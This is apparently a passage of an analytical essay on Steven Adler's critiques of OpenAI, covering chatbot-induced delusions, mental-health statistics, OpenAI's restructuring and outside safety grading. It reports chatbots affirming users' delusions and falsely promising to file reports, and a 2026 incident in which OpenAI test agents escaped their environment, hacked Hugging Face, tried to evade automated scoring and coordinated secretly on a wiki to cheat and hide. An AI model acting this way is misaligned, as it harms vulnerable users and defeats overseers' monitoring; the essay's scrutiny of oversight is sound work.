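Adler thinks such delusions are too common, and their patterns too recognisable, to be a glitch. He also doubts that they are unavoidable with AI, and in his analysis he recommends several changes to the product and the company.

Adler wants chatbots to answer truthfully about their own abilities. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, counts this among Adler's most important recommendations. A developer can tell the model which functions the product has, train it to say that it cannot file reports, and test it with requests like Brooks's. This should be easier than training it to recognise a delusion, because the developer knows the right answer in advance. The developer could also make the chatbot's promise to file a report true by building a real reporting function.

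Adler also wants companies to employ enough support staff and train them to handle reports like Brooks's, so that someone can recognise a crisis and pass it to the right team. But this only helps users who already know something is wrong, and Brooks asked for help after he had stopped believing the delusion.

Adler recommends running safety classifiers on live traffic so that a company can find a conversation while it is going wrong and intervene earlier. These classifiers will produce some false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a delusional spiral, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of all other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so about 4% of its alarms would be real.

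Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does next. Closing accounts on such evidence would be indefensible, but suggesting a break or switching to a more cautious model would barely inconvenience an unaffected user. OpenAI has adopted a version of this approach in GPT-5, which routes sensitive queries to safer models. Privacy concerns need not rule out such monitoring, since Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them.

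Classifiers find only the traits someone has thought to define, so Adler also suggests conceptual search, which uses AI to look for ideas instead of keywords. After learning about Brooks, OpenAI's staff could have searched for other users who believed they had made a world-changing discovery, even if those users never mentioned mathematics.

Adler also suggests that chatbots nudge people to end long chats and start new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, and a new chat removes the accumulated agreement from the model's context. This helps less if the product's memory feature carries the delusion into the new chat. A user who believes he is about to save the world may also ignore the nudge.

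Before Brooks's ordeal, OpenAI's own safety researchers had a similar idea, which was to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. Their study with MIT included a month-long trial with 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some of the researchers' colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the suggestion lapsed until reports of severe harm emerged months later.

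The sceptics had a point about the science. Phang and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so heavy use may be partly a result of isolation rather than its cause. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so a company can reasonably try one on much weaker evidence than it would need to prove that its product makes people ill. The episode supports Adler's complaint better than his 200 messages do, because it shows that the company received a warning and did not change the product in time.

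### OpenAI's response and its figure of 0.07%

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, describes an update to GPT-5 made with input from more than 170 clinicians. The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It promised that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis, as well as suicide and self-harm.

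OpenAI measured the improvement on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems in three ways.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 92% of responses acceptable, up from 27% |
| Clinicians' judgements of responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses |
| Estimate from recent live traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% fewer responses that fell short |

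By the automated score, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, with the new model giving about three undesired responses for every five from GPT-4o. The comparisons use different older models, so their results need not match, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the automated score alone. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. For live traffic, OpenAI gave the relative improvement but not the share of responses that still fell short. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report some outside support from the MIT lab, which found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, although the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

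OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

That number is very sensitive to error, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged just three in every 10,000 unaffected users, those mistakes would account for about 240,000 of the 560,000. Cases the system missed would make the true number higher. The estimate also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it measures how many vulnerable people the product reaches each week rather than how many it harms.

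### The New York Times essay and the erotica plan

The next day the *New York Times* published an essay in which Adler asked why anyone should take such assurances on trust. He was responding to Altman's announcement on 14 October that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults.

Adler had dealt with this subject in 2021, when he led product safety. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's shortened reprint of the essay, describes a customer whose text-based role-playing game ran on OpenAI's models. According to one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were sexually explicit. Some involved children or violent abduction, and sometimes the AI had introduced the theme. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler, who did not object to erotica itself, worried about intense emotional attachment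 among users who were already struggling, which OpenAI lacked the tools to manage. He argued in 2025 that if the company now had such tools, it should show that they worked.

Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from child safety advocates and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who doubted that age checks would keep children away from the material. Even perfect age checks would not satisfy Adler, because he was also worried about adults such as Brooks, who was 47.

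Adler called OpenAI's new statistics a small step, but noted that OpenAI gave no earlier figures to show whether things had improved. He proposed regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. In an earlier post, which Raicu quotes, he had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A fixed schedule would help because companies would have to publish in bad quarters too.

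His criticism is fair, but it applies to only part of what OpenAI published. The company compared the new model's responses with those of older models, but it gave no earlier estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis. Nobody can therefore tell whether 0.07% is better or worse than the figure for May, when Brooks was one of those users.

OpenAI warns that later figures in such a series may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods keep changing. A fall from 0.07% to 0.05% could mean that fewer users were in trouble or that the company had tightened its definition. OpenAI could distinguish the two effects by applying the old and new methods to the same sample whenever it made a change. Readers would still depend on the company's own count, which is why Adler argues more broadly for outside checks.

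### Whether chatbots cause psychosis or worsen it

"AI psychosis" and "chatbot psychosis" are informal terms, not diagnoses. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* uses "AI psychosis" to describe cases in which people develop delusions, or their existing delusions deepen, in association with heavy chatbot use. The definition is deliberately neutral on whether the chatbot is to blame.

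Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, thinks chatbots make psychosis worse but do not cause it. In an interview for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he said chatbots had aggravated recent psychotic episodes in 12 patients. Many of the patients had other risk factors, including earlier mental illness and drug use. He compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. The comparison undercuts his distinction, because smoking does cause cancer in people who would not otherwise have developed it. A chatbot maker's responsibility depends on whether a vulnerable person would have stayed well without the product, and a doctor who meets the patient after the breakdown can rarely know that.

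To estimate how common such cases are, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He assumed that each reader had about 150 friends, relatives and colleagues, which would mean the survey covered about 623,000 people. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, his post on the results, reports 77 cases, or about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year.

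Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 the person had other major risk factors, such as drug use. Another 16 people picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six became fully psychotic with no known warning signs. Counting just this last group, he put the rate at about one in 100,000 a year. Brooks, who had no psychiatric history, would belong to one of the two groups without earlier risk factors.

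These numbers are rough because friends may not know about someone's psychiatric history or notice a delusion the person keeps private. Alexander did test the method by asking the same readers about identical twins and people called Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates. His estimate is far below OpenAI's seven in 10,000 in a single week. The two are compatible because OpenAI counted everyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Alexander's readers counted only people whose trouble they connected with AI.

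Surveys of users give much higher figures. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 11% of people who had turned to chatbots for such support said this had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. That figure covers people who had sought help, among whom symptoms are more common to begin with, and it relies on their own judgement of the cause.

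After Adler published his analysis of one user's case, Haber, Ong and their co-authors (2026) studied chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them members of a support group. The larger sample lets researchers look for patterns that recur across users. But because everyone in it reported harm, the study cannot show how these conversations differ from those of equally heavy users who stayed well, which is also the main limitation of Adler's analysis.

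Other researchers control the conversation themselves. Psychiatrists at Columbia University, including Ragy Girgis and Amandeep Jutla, write prompts with clear signs of delusional thinking and analyse how chatbots respond, according to Columbia Magazine. *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes how a team at MIT simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, presented the work as a first step in the absence of better data. Such experiments can show which chatbots go along with a delusion, but they can't measure the effect on users' health because no real users take part.

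To tell whether chatbots cause mental health problems or worsen existing ones, researchers would have to follow people with similar histories but different chatbot habits, and compare their health over time with the chatbots' replies. The companies hold most of the logs needed for such a study. Mills Rodrigo (June 2026) wrote in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* that the public, clinicians and policymakers still had a great deal to learn.

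In July 2026 Michael Lines sued OpenAI, alleging that weeks of conversation with ChatGPT had led him to believe he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the chat logs show that ChatGPT kept insisting he was Jesus even after Lines said he was worried he was delusional.

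## The case for outside checks: OpenAI's restructuring, the Hugging Face inquiry and company grades

Adler complained that readers had to take OpenAI's word for its mental-health figures. For years OpenAI had asked the public to trust it because a nonprofit with a duty to humanity controlled the business. When the company planned to end that control, Adler and eleven other former employees asked a federal court to hear their objections.

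### Why nonprofit control mattered to staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" partnership, which could raise money from investors but limited how much they could earn. NBC San Diego reports that the nonprofit remained the controlling shareholder. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

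This control matters most when safety and profit conflict. If delaying a model by six months would make a serious accident less likely but cost investors billions, a nonprofit's directors could order the delay because their duty is to the mission. Directors who answer to investors would find it hard to defend. OpenAI's "merge and assist" promise to help a rival is an extreme case, because keeping it could destroy much of the value of the investors' shares.

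The nonprofit had less power in practice than on paper. Its board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Employees and investors could evidently pressure the board into reversing its decision.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This company would take full control of operations, and the nonprofit would keep shares and run charitable projects. The directors' duty to balance profit and purpose is hard to enforce, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, not staff or the public.

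OpenAI had a strong financial reason to go ahead with the restructuring. It had just raised $40 billion in a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Fortune reported that the company had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive the full amount.

### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing the company and Altman for allegedly betraying the nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the judge to accept an amicus brief from the twelve former employees. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a lawsuit inform the court. Most of the twelve had worked on safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

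In the brief, the twelve former employees, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, described nonprofit control as a critical condition of their involvement. They said OpenAI had used it to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some had turned down Google or Anthropic as a result. They also applied Adler's argument about competition to OpenAI's ownership, arguing that the restructured company could no longer credibly promise to merge and assist because its shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety".

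They argued in their brief that removing the nonprofit's controlling role would contradict the company's founding mission and charter, and breach the trust of employees, donors and others who had relied on those commitments. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) notes that the brief opposed OpenAI's attempt to have the suit dismissed.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a much harsher personal declaration. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifetime promises not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature then came to light. Markov, who had since joined Anthropic, concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" and that the charter had been a smokescreen that provided "no real check" on the company.

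The charge that the charter never restrained OpenAI is compatible with the rest of the brief, though it seems to imply that the public would lose little from the nonprofit giving up its power to enforce the charter. A later board could still use a check that the current one neglects, and so could a state attorney general who wants to hold the company to its charitable purpose.

Musk's company xAI competes with OpenAI, but Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest". Markov also told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

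OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It pointed out that a public benefit corporation was the structure used by xAI and by Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the structure is improper in itself, but the brief objected to the nonprofit's loss of control, which could happen even if the nonprofit continued to exist.

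Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief because she found that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a legal remedy, so further testimony has little use. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, when considering whether to block the restructuring while the case continued. Her refusal is therefore little evidence of whether the former employees were right.

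Adler also opposed the restructuring outside Musk's lawsuit. Later in April he signed an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, to stop it. Four others who had joined the amicus brief also signed the letter, as did Lessig and other former OpenAI researchers.

### The restructuring and the verdict

OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

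The Foundation owns 26% of the company but controls it through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The former employees therefore got part of what they had asked for, but many others had also applied pressure, and it is impossible to say how much the employees' filing contributed.

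The new arrangement is still a weak form of outside oversight. When it took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also hopes to fund charitable work from its stake in the company, which is worth many billions of dollars, so it too gains when the company grows quickly.

On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found that he had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

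### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI did not discover that its models were responsible until a week after the breach. Adler had urged companies in April 2025 to monitor their internal use of AI for signs of deception, according to the archive of Adler's newsletter.

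OpenAI's own timeline shows how little it knew about what its agents were doing. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the main part of the attack began. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

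The first announcement left many questions open. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail about the incident and more visibility into how companies use AI internally, beyond the tests they run before a release. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the lead agent had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, posted 13 points to investigate. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with external advisers (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

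On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The company attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model, and acknowledged that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It said it had since improved its monitoring and the isolation of models under test. It did not publish the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would show how far the task itself had encouraged the models to cheat.

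### The limits on the outside reviewers

On the same day, METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of their own. OpenAI had let two METR researchers and Greenblatt onto its premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Choosing Greenblatt counts in OpenAI's favour, since he had already shown in public that he would ask awkward questions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on a total of six days of on-site work and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repetition. METR took no payment. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

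Even with this limited access, the reviewers found that the common explanation of the attack was wrong. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and found that the agents already had a way to cheat on their test, so they did not need Hugging Face's data to get the answers. Most were trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that it would not catch them. METR thanked OpenAI and called the arrangement an excellent precedent for independent investigation.

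Still, the agents had exchanged 70,000 messages. Even if all three reviewers worked on site for all six days, each would have had to read almost 4,000 messages a day, with no time left for interviews or analysis. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, and compared the review to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage. That comparison is too harsh, given how much the team received and learned. His objection is stronger for the matters OpenAI excluded, above all its own conduct. The review explains what the agents did, but the public can't learn from it whether managers ignored warnings.

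A second incident soon showed why that gap mattered. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the public learned of this from Reuters, not from OpenAI. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity.

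The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew by then that its agents were secretly coordinating on an outside website, it had a clear warning of the attack. If it found out only afterwards, its monitoring had failed again. The reviewers could not determine when OpenAI found out because their work covered a single week.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and said it was writing its own framework. The United States largely lacks such a standard, and no law there required the disclosure. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or within two in the worst cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Two members of Congress who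 had asked OpenAI about similar cases said the company had refused to answer.

David Krueger, the AI researcher who had testified in Canada about the risk of extinction, told Nolan that METR, like other outside evaluators, depends on the company's goodwill for access. He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to have as much time and access as they needed. With a legal right of access, evaluators would not have to fear losing permission, but dozens of independent evaluators would still be hard to find because many qualified people have worked for the companies or hope to.

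### Guidelight's standards and grades

By then, Adler had started a nonprofit that does not depend on such permission. He founded Guidelight AI Standards in May 2026 with Page Hedley, another former OpenAI employee. It writes concrete safety standards for frontier AI companies and grades the companies against them. Its rules bar it from taking money from frontier companies, according to Mint Research (2026).

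Guidelight's standards cover transparency and capability testing, two subjects on which Adler had criticised companies since he left OpenAI. Such standards turn his call for minimum practices into criteria that others can apply. Outsiders can use written criteria to identify which requirements a company has not met, whereas any company can claim to do "adequate testing". Governments could later adopt such criteria as law, but until they do, a company that ignores a bad grade risks only damage to its reputation.

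Investors can also put pressure on AI companies. Musk's SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, and Guidelight's campaign included a letter asking SpaceX investors to demand disclosure of xAI's safety record. American law makes a company liable for misleading statements or important omissions in the prospectus for a share offering, so the company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But a prospectus only has to cover what matters to investors. The company may not have to disclose a danger that falls mainly on other people unless it is likely to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

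In August 2026 Guidelight graded companies' safeguards on their internal use of AI, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F. OpenAI shared the top grade only weeks after its own agents had broken into another company unnoticed, so the top grade does not guarantee that a company's safeguards work. The ranking could still be right if OpenAI's rivals are worse protected and have just been luckier, or if they have had incidents nobody knows about.

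The companies may prefer to write the rules themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Such a body would know far more than Guidelight about what happens inside its member companies. But those companies would set their own pass mark, and a company that refused to join, as Meta might, would not be bound by the rules.

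### Whether the grades measure safety or disclosure

A grader who relies on public evidence can give credit only for what a company reveals. Suppose a standard lists ten safeguards. Company A uses eight but describes only four in public, while company B uses five and describes them all. Company B scores five out of ten and company A scores four, although company A is better protected.

Guidelight's method can be defended as an incentive for companies to disclose their practices. Company A could double its score just by publishing what it already does, and outsiders could then examine its claims. Treating silence as failure also removes the advantage of hiding a weakness. But a company that describes its safeguards in detail may still apply them badly, and graders who read only the description would not notice.

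Companies are also justified in keeping some safety details secret, because a full account of how they detect a misbehaving model could help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid detection. Financial auditors see a company's confidential records but publish only their opinion. AI auditors with similar access could check whether a safeguard works without revealing how. For now they would need the companies' consent, so they would face the difficulty that Krueger described.

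Other graders offer a partial check on Guidelight's results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also puts Anthropic first. But its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth and xAI seventh, with a failing grade, whereas Guidelight placed xAI above Meta. These results are compatible, since the index covers six broad areas and Guidelight's August grades covered only one, but they show that a company's rank depends heavily on what the grader measures. The agreement on Anthropic also doesn't resolve the worry about disclosure, because the Future of Life Institute attributes the company's lead partly to its relatively strong transparency.

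Guidelight also has friendly contacts in the companies it grades. In July, it and Encode organised the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed in a personal capacity. Guidelight might hesitate to embarrass companies whose scientists it needs for its campaigns, although it gave Meta an F a month after Meta's chief scientist signed.

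Adler still holds some OpenAI equity. This made his opposition to the restructuring more credible, because investors wanted the change and it might have made his shares more valuable. But it also gives him a financial interest in grading OpenAI well and its competitors poorly. OpenAI's joint top grade does not show that the shares influenced him, particularly since Anthropic received the same grade. Guidelight's refusal of company money prevents new conflicts of this kind but does not remove one that a founder already had. Adler could end the conflict by selling the shares or giving them away. Until he does, the best test of whether OpenAI's grade is fair would be for outsiders to score the same evidence.
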